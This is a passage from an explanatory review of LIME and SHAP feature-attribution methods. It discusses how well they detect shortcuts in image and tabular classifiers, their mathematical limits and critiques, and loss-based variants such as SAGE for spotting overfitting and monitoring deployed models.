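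The test images contained the same artefact in the same proportion. For all three artefacts, the network's test performance rose with the level of contamination and was almost perfect at 100%, so test performance did not reveal the shortcut.

Sun and colleagues scored the explanations in two ways. *Confounder sensitivity* is the share of the artefact's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution scores. A perfect score is 1, and a random heatmap would score about 0.1. *Explanation similarity* is a correlation between the heatmaps of the same X-ray with and without the artefact. A low value is better, because the heatmaps should differ if the artefact changes the prediction.

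They applied five methods to the trained network, all with default settings: LIME, SHAP's partition explainer, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, and Gifsplanation, which generates a version of the image that would get the opposite diagnosis. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that first produces a heatmap for each disease and then bases its diagnosis on the heatmaps.

SHAP did best of the five. It was extremely good at detecting tags, and in example images that contained an artefact, it tended to mark only the artefact. It did poorly on the bright lines, which only Attri-Net marked in a way people could interpret in the example images. Guided backpropagation gave similar sensitivity scores whether or not the network relied on the artefact. The researchers recommend SHAP over the other four methods, including LIME, for checking an existing network. Attri-Net had the most balanced results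 overall, but using it means replacing the classifier.

These results come only from images whose predicted class changed when the artefact was added or removed, with at most 100 images per setting. This rule ensures the artefact mattered in every scored image, but it excludes weaker effects, such as a tag that raises the probability of disease from 0.60 to 0.90. An auditor would want to know about those too, because they could change the predicted class for other patients.

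The rule also makes the results at 0% contamination hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues argue that a good method should have a sensitivity of 0 there, because the network never saw the artefact in training. But the artefact changed the network's answer in every scored image, perhaps because it looked unfamiliar or covered part of the heart, so marking it would be correct. At 100% contamination, some results are missing because no prediction changed. The study is good evidence that SHAP can reveal a small tag that determines a diagnosis, but it provides little evidence about artefacts with weaker effects.

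### Why the results differ

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP can reliably identify faulty behaviour, but Zhou and colleagues doubt that attribution methods can detect shortcuts. They disagree partly because they planted different kinds of shortcut. LIME and most versions of SHAP score whole words or patches, so they work best when the shortcut fits inside one of these units. A single planted word is exactly one unit, and a small tag often fits inside one, which is how Sun and colleagues explain SHAP's success with tags.

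Suppose an X-ray is 320 pixels wide and has three bright vertical lines running from top to bottom, each four pixels wide. SHAP stops dividing the image at blocks 40 pixels wide, and each line falls in a different column of blocks. Those three columns cover 37.5% of the image. Even if they share all the credit equally, only about a quarter of their pixels can be in the top 10%, so the sensitivity is about 0.27. A tag that fits inside one block could score 1. The heatmap for the lines highlights the right blocks, but a person would see three broad bands and might not connect them with the thin lines.

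Zhou and colleagues suggest that when LIME divides an image into patches, it may not give a faint artefact its own patch. They varied how visible each artefact was, for example by changing the watermark's font size. Gradient SHAP was better at finding watermarks when they were larger, but the other combinations of method and artefact showed no consistent trend. Auditors need more help finding small watermarks, because they can often see large ones themselves.

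The two studies also score heatmaps differently. Suppose a tag covers 1% of an image and receives 30% of the total credit, with its pixels ranked highest. Sun and colleagues would give this heatmap a perfect sensitivity of 1, while Zhou and colleagues would give it 30%, when the correct answer is close to 100%. Each rule suits its experiment, because credit given outside the artefact was always a mistake in Zhou's coin-flip data, where nothing else could predict the label, but might be correct in Sun's X-rays, where the network could also use the heart.

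A method can also score well because it resembles the scoring rule. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) score concepts such as "smiling" by hiding the relevant part of an image and recording the change in output. They compare these scores with reference values also obtained by hiding parts of images. They acknowledge that this could inflate their results and ran another experiment to address it.

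These studies used different versions of SHAP, and success with one does not guarantee success with another. Sun and colleagues used the partition explainer, Zhou and colleagues used Gradient SHAP, and the birds-and-dogs study used Kernel SHAP. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first test their chosen method on a model trained so that it is certain to use a known feature.

### False alarms

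A heatmap can give a false alarm by marking a tag that the model ignores. These false alarms matter most when few models use the tag. Suppose one model in ten uses it, and the heatmaps mark it for 90% of those models and 50% of the others. Only one in six of the models with a marked tag would then actually use it as a shortcut.

Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already found that some attribution methods were more prone to such errors than others. Adebayo and colleagues later found false alarms with gradient methods. The most direct evidence about any version of SHAP comes from *Feature salience*, in which Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on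 none in the third.

The networks trained on the first version had learned the shortcut. Their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random dog picture above a random cat picture, was 0.92 when the watermark predicted the class and 0.79 when it did not. Yet their heatmaps looked much like those of the other networks. In all three cases, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the mark was present and about the average when it was absent. For Gradient SHAP, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 63% of the variation in these scores, while whether the watermark had predicted the class or been evenly distributed during training explained only 2%.

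Some of these apparent false alarms may correctly describe the model. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.85 on pictures where most dogs and few cats had the mark. The watermark therefore affected their output even though they could not have learned it as a shortcut. A network trained on evenly distributed watermarks may also need to detect the mark to discount it and classify the animal underneath.

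Researchers call a feature a suppressor if it doesn't predict the label by itself but helps the model interpret other features. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) cites evidence that popular explanation methods that work on any model assign importance to suppressors, even in simple linear problems. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tries to reduce this effect, using artificial images and brain scans with artificial lesions as tests. A highlighted watermark may therefore affect the model's output without being a shortcut. The direction of the effect might help an auditor distinguish suppressors from shortcuts, because a shortcut should usually push predictions towards the same class. Clark and colleagues measured only the size of the scores, so their experiment does not show whether this would work.

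Another of their results is harder to defend. They reversed the brightness encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and light pixels had low ones. The pictures showed the same content and the networks performed equally well. But the change in encoding caused Gradient SHAP to give an area less importance when a watermark was added to it, instead of more.

The study did not test LIME or the versions of SHAP that hide patches, and the image tests of those methods do not give a clean false-alarm rate either. The similarity scores for birds and dogs come from a network that had learned the backgrounds, and Sun and colleagues scored only images in which the artefact changed the answer. Until someone measures the rate, an auditor who sees a marked tag should remove the tag and check whether the classifier's answer changes.

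### Signals that people cannot see

A heatmap may contain evidence of a shortcut that no person would notice. To test this, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human viewer with a second classifier. They used simple pictures of shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or noise across the whole image. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not. They then trained the second classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30 of each. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, not from LIME or SHAP.

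The table shows the second classifier's accuracy; guessing would give 50%. "Unrelated images" lacked the artefact and belonged to classes it did not predict.

| Artefact | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

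For the 3D shapes, the second classifier could identify a shortcut model almost perfectly from unrelated images, although the heatmaps contained no sign that a person could use. Identifying one required 70 models known to use the same shortcut, and an auditor who had those would already know what to look for. The second classifier may also have recognised a side effect of training on altered images rather than reliance on the shortcut.

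The study also casts doubt on the similarity scores used in earlier tests. Random heatmaps had a similarity of 0.965 out of 1 with the ideal map in a toy example, but almost zero with the real heatmaps in the birds-and-dogs study. A score such as 0.6 therefore means little unless the researchers also report what a random heatmap would score on the same images.

Some shortcuts are invisible in the original image too. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, note that networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot point to the features that reveal it. They propose comparing heatmaps automatically instead of inspecting them one by one. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, found that networks trained on breast scans can use the strength of the scanner's magnet, which affects the whole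 image, as a shortcut. These networks had high validation accuracy but did poorly on unbiased test data. Hiding patches cannot isolate a signal that affects the whole image, such as magnet strength or a sepia tone.

### Dark corners in melanoma images

In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. They trained 30 networks to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The networks' mean AUC was 0.85, compared with the roughly 0.79 that earlier work reported for dermatologists. The researchers then applied Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM to a random selection of the networks.

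Of two networks with the same AUC, one correctly diagnosed melanoma with 99.9% confidence, while the other diagnosed a harmless mole with 99.6% confidence. The second network's heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. Young and colleagues concluded that it had learned to use the corners, which have nothing to do with the disease.

The heatmaps were reasonably stable. Heatmaps from two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same network and image had an average similarity of 0.92, while those from networks with equal AUCs differed by about 20% on average. Random sampling alone therefore probably does not explain the differences between networks. Scrambling a network's weights also changed its heatmaps, so the heatmaps depended on what the network had learned.

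However, these checks do not show that the corners affected the diagnosis, because the researchers did not lighten or crop them to see whether the second network would change its answer. The agreement between Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM is some evidence that the corners mattered, but dark corners are conspicuous, and the watermark experiments show that several attribution methods can highlight the same conspicuous feature whatever the model has learned. Young and colleagues also acknowledge that their small dataset made overfitting more likely and that most heatmaps did not clearly show anything medically relevant.

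Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, search ordinary photographs for shortcuts more directly. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches, so the researchers can leave out a patch instead of covering it with grey, which might itself affect the output. They remove each of the 196 patches in turn and compare the effects of patches inside and outside a box around the object. In some classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, several models relied strongly on patches outside the box for many images, often because of watermarks or backgrounds. But removing one patch at a time can miss a watermark that covers two patches, if either half is enough for the model to recognise it.

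## Why can LIME and SHAP misdescribe a model?

LIME and SHAP both run a classifier on altered copies of an input and then summarise the outputs as one number per feature. This can misdescribe the classifier if the copies are unlike anything in its training data, if there are too few of them for a stable result, or if one number is too little to describe what a feature does. There are also mathematical limits on what anyone can infer from the scores, even when they are computed perfectly.

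### Copies that could never be real inputs

Removing features produces photographs with grey patches, sentences without verbs, and table rows that combine one person's age with another's career. Training does not ensure that a classifier handles such inputs sensibly, but LIME and SHAP still use its outputs on them to calculate their scores.

In an extreme case, a classifier's outputs for feature combinations that never occur in the data determine the whole explanation. Suppose the tag and the opacity always occur together, in half of the X-rays. The classifier outputs 0.95 for images with both and 0.05 for images with neither. The data don't determine its output u for a tag alone or w for an opacity alone. If SHAP copies missing values from other images whether or not they fit the remaining features (independent replacement), the tag's score in an image with both features is 0.225 + (u −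 w)/4. The score is 0.45 if u is 0.95 and w is 0.05, and zero if those values are swapped, although the two classifiers agree on every real image.

This is a fault when the missing combinations could never occur. A tag without an opacity could appear in another hospital, so an auditor wants to know what the classifier would do with it. But a loan applicant cannot be five years old with 20 years of work experience, so the classifier's output for that row should not matter. In Frye and colleagues' outlier test, splicing examples together spoiled between a quarter and two thirds of the explanations.

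Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, describe a related problem with explaining a group of similar examples, such as older patients. If two models give the same answers for everyone in the group, the explanation of the group should be the same for both. LIME and Kernel SHAP may give different explanations, because both methods use inputs from outside the group, where the models may differ. Averaging the members' scores doesn't fix this. They propose recomputing each explanation using only examples from the group, but this can hide shortcuts. If every image in the group has a tag, every replacement value is also a tag, so the tag's SHAP score falls to zero.

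Other repairs, such as conditional replacement and LIME-LLM's fluent rewrites, fill the gaps with realistic content. These can also hide a shortcut, because a gap-filling program that has learned that cloudy lungs usually come with a tag may put the tag back after LIME or SHAP has removed it.

### LIME's settings and random samples

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that badly chosen settings can make LIME miss important features. Lundberg and Lee's sickness score shows how the kernel width, which sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance, can do this. The score is 5 for a patient with one symptom, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. These are LIME's weights for a patient with both, using all four possible copies and Euclidean distance:

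| Kernel width σ | Weight of each symptom |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.86 |
| 1 | −0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.00 |
| 3 | +0.78 |
| Very large | +1.00 |

With a narrow kernel, LIME mainly compares the patient with copies that lack one symptom. Those copies have a higher score, so each symptom seems to lower the score. A wide kernel gives more weight to the copy with no symptoms, whose score is zero, so each symptom seems to raise the score. At a width of about 1.4, the two effects cancel and LIME gives the model's only two features coefficients of zero. The fit's R² is also about zero at that width, which would warn a user who checked it. Refitting with several widths would reveal the change of sign.

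How an image is divided into patches matters for a similar reason. Suppose a classifier's yes-or-no output depends on a tag that it can recognise from either half. If the whole tag lies in one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1. If a boundary splits the tag between two patches, hiding only one of them doesn't change the output. Each half gets a weight of only 0.27 with a kernel width of 1, and 0.02 with a width of 0.5. A user can check for this by dividing the image in several ways or by hiding neighbouring patches together.

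Random sampling adds another source of error, because the weights depend on which copies the program draws. The exception is a classifier that really is a weighted sum of the parts, where any large enough set of copies gives the same weights. If the weighted sum typically misses the classifier's output by 0.2, and all copies count equally, a weight has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 copies and 0.006 with 5,000. Distance weighting makes the error larger, because distant copies contribute little. Using more copies reduces the error, and it greatly improved LIME's precision in Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted words. Fixing the random seed makes an explanation repeatable but no more accurate.

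Explanations can also change when the input changes slightly. Galinkin cites a 2018 study by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which found that methods that perturb the input gave less consistent explanations of slightly modified inputs than gradient methods did. Some of this inconsistency may come from the model itself, because its output can change sharply between similar inputs.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* defines the SHAP values of an input x₀ as locally stable if, throughout a region around x₀, the score of each feature j stays within a tolerance εⱼ of its score at x₀. The scores always add up to the output minus a fixed average, so if they are locally stable, the output in that region can differ from the output at x₀ by at most ε₁ + … + ε_d. If the output changes by more than that, at least one score must change by more than its tolerance.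 In one of the paper's examples, age had a positive score for some people and a negative score for others of the same or nearly the same age. An auditor who looked at only one of these scores could draw the wrong conclusion about how the model uses age, so the paper recommends looking at several SHAP values together.

A stable model does not guarantee stable explanations. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) examines whether two inputs' explanations converge as the inputs become identical. According to the paper, SHAP may meet this condition only under restrictive assumptions, including a smooth model and a continuous distribution of reference data. A decision tree isn't smooth, because its output jumps at every split.

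### Interactions that a single score cannot show

Here are three classifiers with two yes-or-no features. The reference data contain the four combinations equally often.

| | Each feature adds 0.45 | Both are needed | The two must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both features | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Output with only one | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| SHAP score of each, when both are present | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
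| LIME weight of each, all copies equal | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |

SHAP gives the same explanation for all three, because each has an average output of 0.45 and SHAP divides the remaining 0.45 equally between the two features. An auditor couldn't tell from the scores whether removing one feature would halve the output, cut it by two thirds or reduce it to zero. LIME distinguishes the three, but for the third it gives both features a weight of zero, although removing either one changes the output from 0.90 to 0. An auditor could spot this problem from the R² of LIME's fit, which is 1 for the first classifier, 0.67 for the second and 0 for the third.

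Explaining a varied sample of inputs can also reveal a difference between classifiers that a single explanation does not show. For an example with neither feature, SHAP gives each feature a score of −0.225 in the first classifier, −0.075 in the second and +0.225 in the third.

Interaction scores address the problem directly. For two features, the usual score is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), where v is the average output when only the named features are known. It equals 0, 0.15 and 0.45 for the three classifiers. Galinkin notes that Tree SHAP can estimate interaction scores. But lists of these scores soon become too long for a person to read, since thirty features form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

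Another option is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature cannot represent some very simple functions, even when only one group of features is correlated, and that group scores can. Its networks learn the groups during training, so using the method means replacing the classifier. The difficulty remains for existing classifiers, as LIME's lower precision on planted two-word shortcuts showed.

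### When methods disagree about the same prediction

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues gave the name "disagreement problem" to the fact that different methods can explain the same prediction differently. The pneumonia classifier is a small example. For an image with both tag and opacity, the opacity's score depends on the method:

| Method | Opacity's score |
|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights, explaining the probability | 0.125 |
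| LIME, equal weights, explaining the yes-or-no verdict | 0 |
| SHAP, independent replacement | 0.064 |
| SHAP, conditional replacement | 0.189 |

The four numbers differ because each comes from a different comparison, and none of them is a mistake. An auditor can resolve this kind of disagreement by deciding which comparison the audit needs. An average of the four would have no useful interpretation. Even when LIME and SHAP agree, both can make the same error, because they often use similarly unrealistic copies.

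Explanation methods that look very different may agree when they make the same comparison. SmoothGrad, for example, averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Galinkin describes a result by Agarwal and colleagues that SmoothGrad gives the same explanation, on average, as a variant of LIME for continuous data if both use the same normally distributed noise. This suggests that some disagreement between perturbation and gradient methods comes from differences in how large a region around the input they cover.

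SHAP can also misdescribe a model when it approximates Shapley values, because the approximation can rank features in the wrong order. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP package's scores with exact Shapley values for decision trees trained on six datasets with yes-or-no features. The package ranked every pair of features correctly for only 3.5% of the 3,200 inputs, and got more than eight pairs wrong for 30%. The largest datasets had ten features, or 45 pairs. Some of the errors may be trivial, because the count ignores how close the two scores were. Even so, a user of such a tree would do better to compute the exact values, which an efficient algorithm can do.

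These errors are all accidental, but Galinkin also warns that a developer can hide a model's bias by deliberately making its explanations mislead an auditor.

### What the impossibility theorem says

Better sampling and exact calculation can't remove every limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether someone who sees only the scores can tell how the model behaves near the input, such as whether its output would rise or fall if a feature increased. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

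- **The method is complete.** Its scores add up to the output for the input minus the average output over the reference data.
- **The method is linear.** In effect, if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- **The class of possible models is moderately rich.** It includes functions made of many straight pieces, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

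The theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It limits how well any rule based on the method's scores can decide between two descriptions of the model's nearby behaviour. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and its specificity is its chance of reporting that the behaviour is absent when it is. When both are measured on the models that are hardest for the rule, their sum cannot exceed 1, which a coin toss achieves. A rule with a sensitivity of 90% therefore has a specificity of at most 10%.

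For example, suppose a model predicts a risk from age alone. Every reference patient is under 40 or over 60, and the model gives all of them a risk of 0.4. It gives a 50-year-old a risk of 0.6, so completeness requires a score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for age. But the predicted risk could be rising at 50, from 0.5 at 49 to 0.7 at 51, or falling from 0.7 to 0.5, or constant. The score is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the output at 50 and the average output for the reference patients. If the predicted risk at 50 were 0.4, the score would be zero, even if the risk changed steeply with age around 50.

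Despite the theorem, an auditor can still find out how the output changes with a feature in several ways. If the auditor knows that the model is linear, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times the distance of its value from the average. A positive score for an above-average value therefore means that the output rises with the feature, and so does a negative score for a below-average value. For extremely small changes in a feature, the gradient shows how the output changes. For larger ones, the auditor can run the model directly, in this case for a patient of 49 and one of 51. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* adds that SHAP values become informative when they come with a guarantee of local stability. LIME's constant and weights need not add up to the output, so LIME is generally not complete and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

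The theorem also concerns the worst case. It proves that the scores mislead for some models but doesn't show how often training produces such models, so it is compatible with SHAP's success at finding small planted tags. *Sum-of-Parts* points out that the proof relies on complicated functions with many pieces.

### An irrelevant feature with the largest SHAP score

Another criticism is about what exact SHAP scores mean for a single prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a classifier with four features, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. When all four features are 0, it outputs 0.

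Here, a feature counts as relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. The only such set in this case is x₂, x₃ and x₄. When all three are 0, the output is 0 whatever x₁ is, so they are relevant and x₁ is irrelevant.

To compute the SHAP scores, they treat all 16 combinations as equally likely. Three of the 16 produce a 1, so the average output is 3/16. If it is known that x₁ is 0, the average rises to 3/8, because a 1 is impossible when x₁ is 1. The score of x₁ is the mean of its effects in the four positions in which it could be added:

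| Position of x₁ | Effect on the average output |
|---|---|
| First | +3/16 |
| Second | +1/4 |
| Third | +1/4 |
| Last | 0 |

The mean is 0.172. The same calculation gives a score of −0.120 for each of x₂, x₃ and x₄, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

Marques-Silva and Huang then examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature got the largest score for at least one input in 1.9% of the functions, but in only 0.16% of all function-input pairs. A milder error, in which an irrelevant feature outranks at least one relevant feature, occurred for at least one input in 62% of the functions, and in 10% of the pairs. Real classifiers are not drawn at random from all possible functions, so their rates could be higher or lower.

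The opposite error could be more serious in an audit for shortcuts. Huang and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier that uses x₁ to choose between two other features, outputting x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. When all three features are 1, the SHAP score of x₁ is exactly zero. If only x₂ is known, adding x₁ raises the average output by 0.25. If only x₃ is known, adding x₁ lowers it by 0.25, and the two effects cancel. If x₁ were a hospital tag, an auditor could not tell from this explanation that the classifier used it. The explanation for the input 1, 0, 1 would show that it did, since x₁ gets −0.25 there.

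#### The replies

These are tiny yes-or-no functions, but in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give similar examples with more than two feature values or more than two classes. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still call the use of Shapley values in explainable AI a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

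Another defence of the scores is that their signs make sense. In the first example, x₁ has a positive score because its value pushes the output towards 1, while the other three features push it towards 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because x₁ plays no role in producing the output of 0 and could not change it by itself.

Much of the dispute is about what the score should measure. SHAP measures how a feature's value moves the expected output away from the average, while the critics consider a feature relevant if it helps guarantee the output. The classifier uses x₁, since changing it would change the output for an input of 0, 1, 0, 0. An auditor checking which features the classifier uses would therefore be right to notice x₁, but it would be wrong to tell the person whose features are all 0 that x₁ was the main reason for the decision.

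The critics have also proposed a fix that keeps Shapley values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that the fault lies in v(S), the average output that SHAP assigns to a set of known features, not in Shapley's rule for dividing that value among them. Suppose instead that v(S) is 1 if the set's values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, v(S) is then 1 only for sets that contain x₂, x₃ and x₄, so each of those features gets 1/3 and x₁ gets zero. The paper proposes several new choices of v, some of which avoid all the known problems. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same position and advises against using existing versions of SHAP where rigour is essential.

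The new scores can be hard to compute. Checking that a set of values guarantees a prediction means ruling out every exception, which may be impossible in practice for a large neural network. Huang and Marques-Silva argued in 2023 that, even for some classifiers whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute, no efficient method could respect relevance unless P = NP. Létoffé and colleagues identify types of classifier for which the new scores are practical to compute. They also suggest a change to the SHAP software that removes some of the problems with almost no loss of speed.

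### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* that an explanation may justify the model's output after the fact instead of describing how the input led to it. They call this explanatory inversion. A feature could then score highly merely because it is correlated with the output.

To test for this, they trained models on artificial data and added a misleading feature only at test time, so the models couldn't have learned to use it. In a table, they made a meaningless column correlate with the correct answer. In pictures of circles and squares, they put a bright pixel in the corner of every square. They also usually inserted another word, such as "peach", into sentences that belonged to the positive class because they contained "apple" or "banana".

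Their inversion score combines two quantities, R and F:

IS = √[ (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 ]

R is the correlation between changes in a feature's score and changes in the output when the feature is altered. F measures faithfulness as the average change in output when each feature is masked, weighted by the features' scores. An IS of 0% is ideal, and 100% means complete inversion. The last column of the table shows the effect of the proposed remedy.

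| Model | Method | Normal test data | Misleading feature added | Misleading feature added, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, table | SHAP | 25.7% | 42.3% | 32.6% |
| Neural network, table | LIME | 26.8% | 43.6% | 33.8% |
| Image network | SHAP | 46.4% | 62.8% | 26.7% |
| Image network | LIME | 53.8% | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| Text network | SHAP | 60.9% | 70.8% | 61.6% |
| Text network | LIME | 58.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |

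The inversion scores rose in every row when the misleading feature was added, but it is doubtful that they measure inversion. SHAP scores must add up to the output minus the average, so they must change when the output changes, and R penalizes them for this. F depends on the size of the features' effects as well as the accuracy of their scores. If masking any one feature changes the output by 0.1, F cannot exceed 0.1 however accurate the feature scores are, and the inversion score is at least 64%.

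The models may also have responded to the added feature. A network that has never seen a bright corner pixel can still react to one, and a heatmap that marks the pixel would then be correct. If a model ignores a feature, exact SHAP with independent replacement gives that feature zero credit, so any credit it receives under that method must come from approximation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that conditional replacement does not guarantee zero credit for an ignored feature.

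A simpler measurement in the same study is more convincing. Tan and colleagues knew which columns in the table determined the answer, so they compared the explanations with those columns, using a similarity score that is 100% for a perfect match. Adding the misleading column made the neural network's explanations worse, but only moderately. Their scores fell from 88.4% to 83.3% for SHAP and from 89.1% to 85.2% for LIME.

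The remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, changes each feature slightly several times without changing the prediction and recomputes the feature's score each time. If the score moves by δ on average, the method divides the original score by 1 + λδ, where the user chooses λ. This lowers unstable scores. In the main experiments, the method made three such changes per feature.

The remedy lowered the inversion scores in the table, in one case from 62.8% to 26.7%. But it reduced the rise in inversion caused by the misleading feature by an average of only 1.8 percentage points across all the methods and types of data. For LIME, the rise became larger in three of the five models tested. The remedy can only shrink features' scores, so it cannot raise the score of a shortcut that LIME or SHAP has missed, and it barely changes a score that is wrong but stable.

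## Can attributions tell overfitting from learning?

Because LIME and ordinary SHAP explain a model's output without using the labels, their scores don't show whether a feature brings the output closer to the right answer. A feature that only helped the model memorise its training examples can score as high as one that carries real information. To tell the two kinds of feature apart, an auditor needs labelled examples that the model has not seen, or a second model trained on different examples.

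### Equal credit for a memorised feature

Suppose half the patients in a dataset are ill, and a model would output 0.5 for everyone if it did not use record numbers. These numbers have nothing to do with illness, but the model has memorised which ones belong to ill patients in the training data, so it moves the output to 0.9 for some numbers and 0.1 for others. For training patients, the move is always towards the correct label, so the squared error (the squared difference between the output and the correct label, 1 or 0) is 0.1² = 0.01. For new patients, the move is towards the correct label only half the time, so the squared error is 0.01 for half of them and 0.81 for the other half, an average of 0.41.

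| | Training patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value of the record number | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Squared error with the record number | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Squared error without it | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error removed by the record number | 0.24 | −0.16 |

A SHAP bar chart would look the same for both sets of patients, although the feature nearly eliminates the error in one set and increases it in the other. Anyone who sees a record number in the chart can tell that something is wrong. A model can also memorise patients by their exact blood pressure readings, which is harder to spot because a long bar for blood pressure would look medically sensible.

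Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, produced this effect with a real training program. They generated 20 random features and a random target independent of them, then trained XGBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees, on a small sample. The model overfitted, and mean SHAP values with independent replacement showed that it relied on several features. Permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much the error rises, showed all 20 to be irrelevant on test data.

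Both results were correct, because the model used the features but they did not help it predict. Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend SHAP for finding what a model relies on, and an error-based method, applied to unseen data, for finding what helps it generalise.

### Dividing the error instead of the output

SHAP can also divide a model's loss, the penalty for a wrong output, among the features. For an example x with label y, the value of a set of known features S becomes

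v(S) = ℓ(average output, y) − ℓ(expected output given S, y)

where ℓ is the loss, such as squared error. A positive score means that the feature reduced the error on that example. For a new patient whose record number moves the output the wrong way, the score is 0.25 − 0.81 = −0.56. When it moves the right way, the score is +0.24. The average is −0.16, as in the table.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, turned this average into a global method called SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE). They estimate the average directly by sampling, which took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model runs than explaining every example and averaging the results. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) includes an implementation.

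SAGE can detect a harmful feature that permutation importance misses. If an auditor shuffles the record numbers of new patients, the model gets one meaningless number in place of another. The error stays at 0.41, so the permutation importance is zero. SAGE compares the model's error with and without the number, and the score of −0.16 shows that the model would do better without it.

SAGE's advantage is smaller in other respects. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of feature subsets from five datasets and checked how well the sum of each method's scores over a subset predicted the retrained model's loss. SAGE's correlations were the best or close to it, but permutation importance came within about 0.003 on every dataset. A high SAGE score is also not always a reason to keep a feature in a new model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke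 and Nguyen in which Shapley's axioms do not lead to a good selection of features.

*Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs* (2020) uses Shapley values to split the gap between training and test loss among components inside a neural network. It then divides each component's share of the gap by the amount by which that component reduced the training loss. The same ratio works for the record number, which widens the gap from 0 to 0.40 and reduces the training error by 0.24. The ratio is 1.67, and any ratio above 1 means that the error on new data went up.

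#### Watching a model after deployment

Lundberg and colleagues used loss scores to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. From records of 147,000 procedures, they used the first year to train the model and treated the next three years as deployment. Two thirds of the way through the records, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error, but the loss score for room 6 changed sharply at that point.

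Using the scores, they also found two problems they had not planted. The general anaesthesia feature caused a spike in the error because the hospital's record system was temporarily misconfigured. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the error during training and early deployment, but then helped less and less and eventually made predictions worse. New technology and staffing had changed how long the procedure for treating the disorder took.

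This kind of monitoring needs correct labels soon after the predictions. A hospital knows how long an operation took as soon as it ends, but may wait much longer to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

### Noisy columns in tree ensembles

Tree ensembles are especially likely to assign importance to noise when a column has many different values. At each split, the training procedure searches for the division that most reduces the training error. A column with two values can be divided in only one way, but a column of record numbers can be divided in hundreds, and some of them will fit the training labels by luck.

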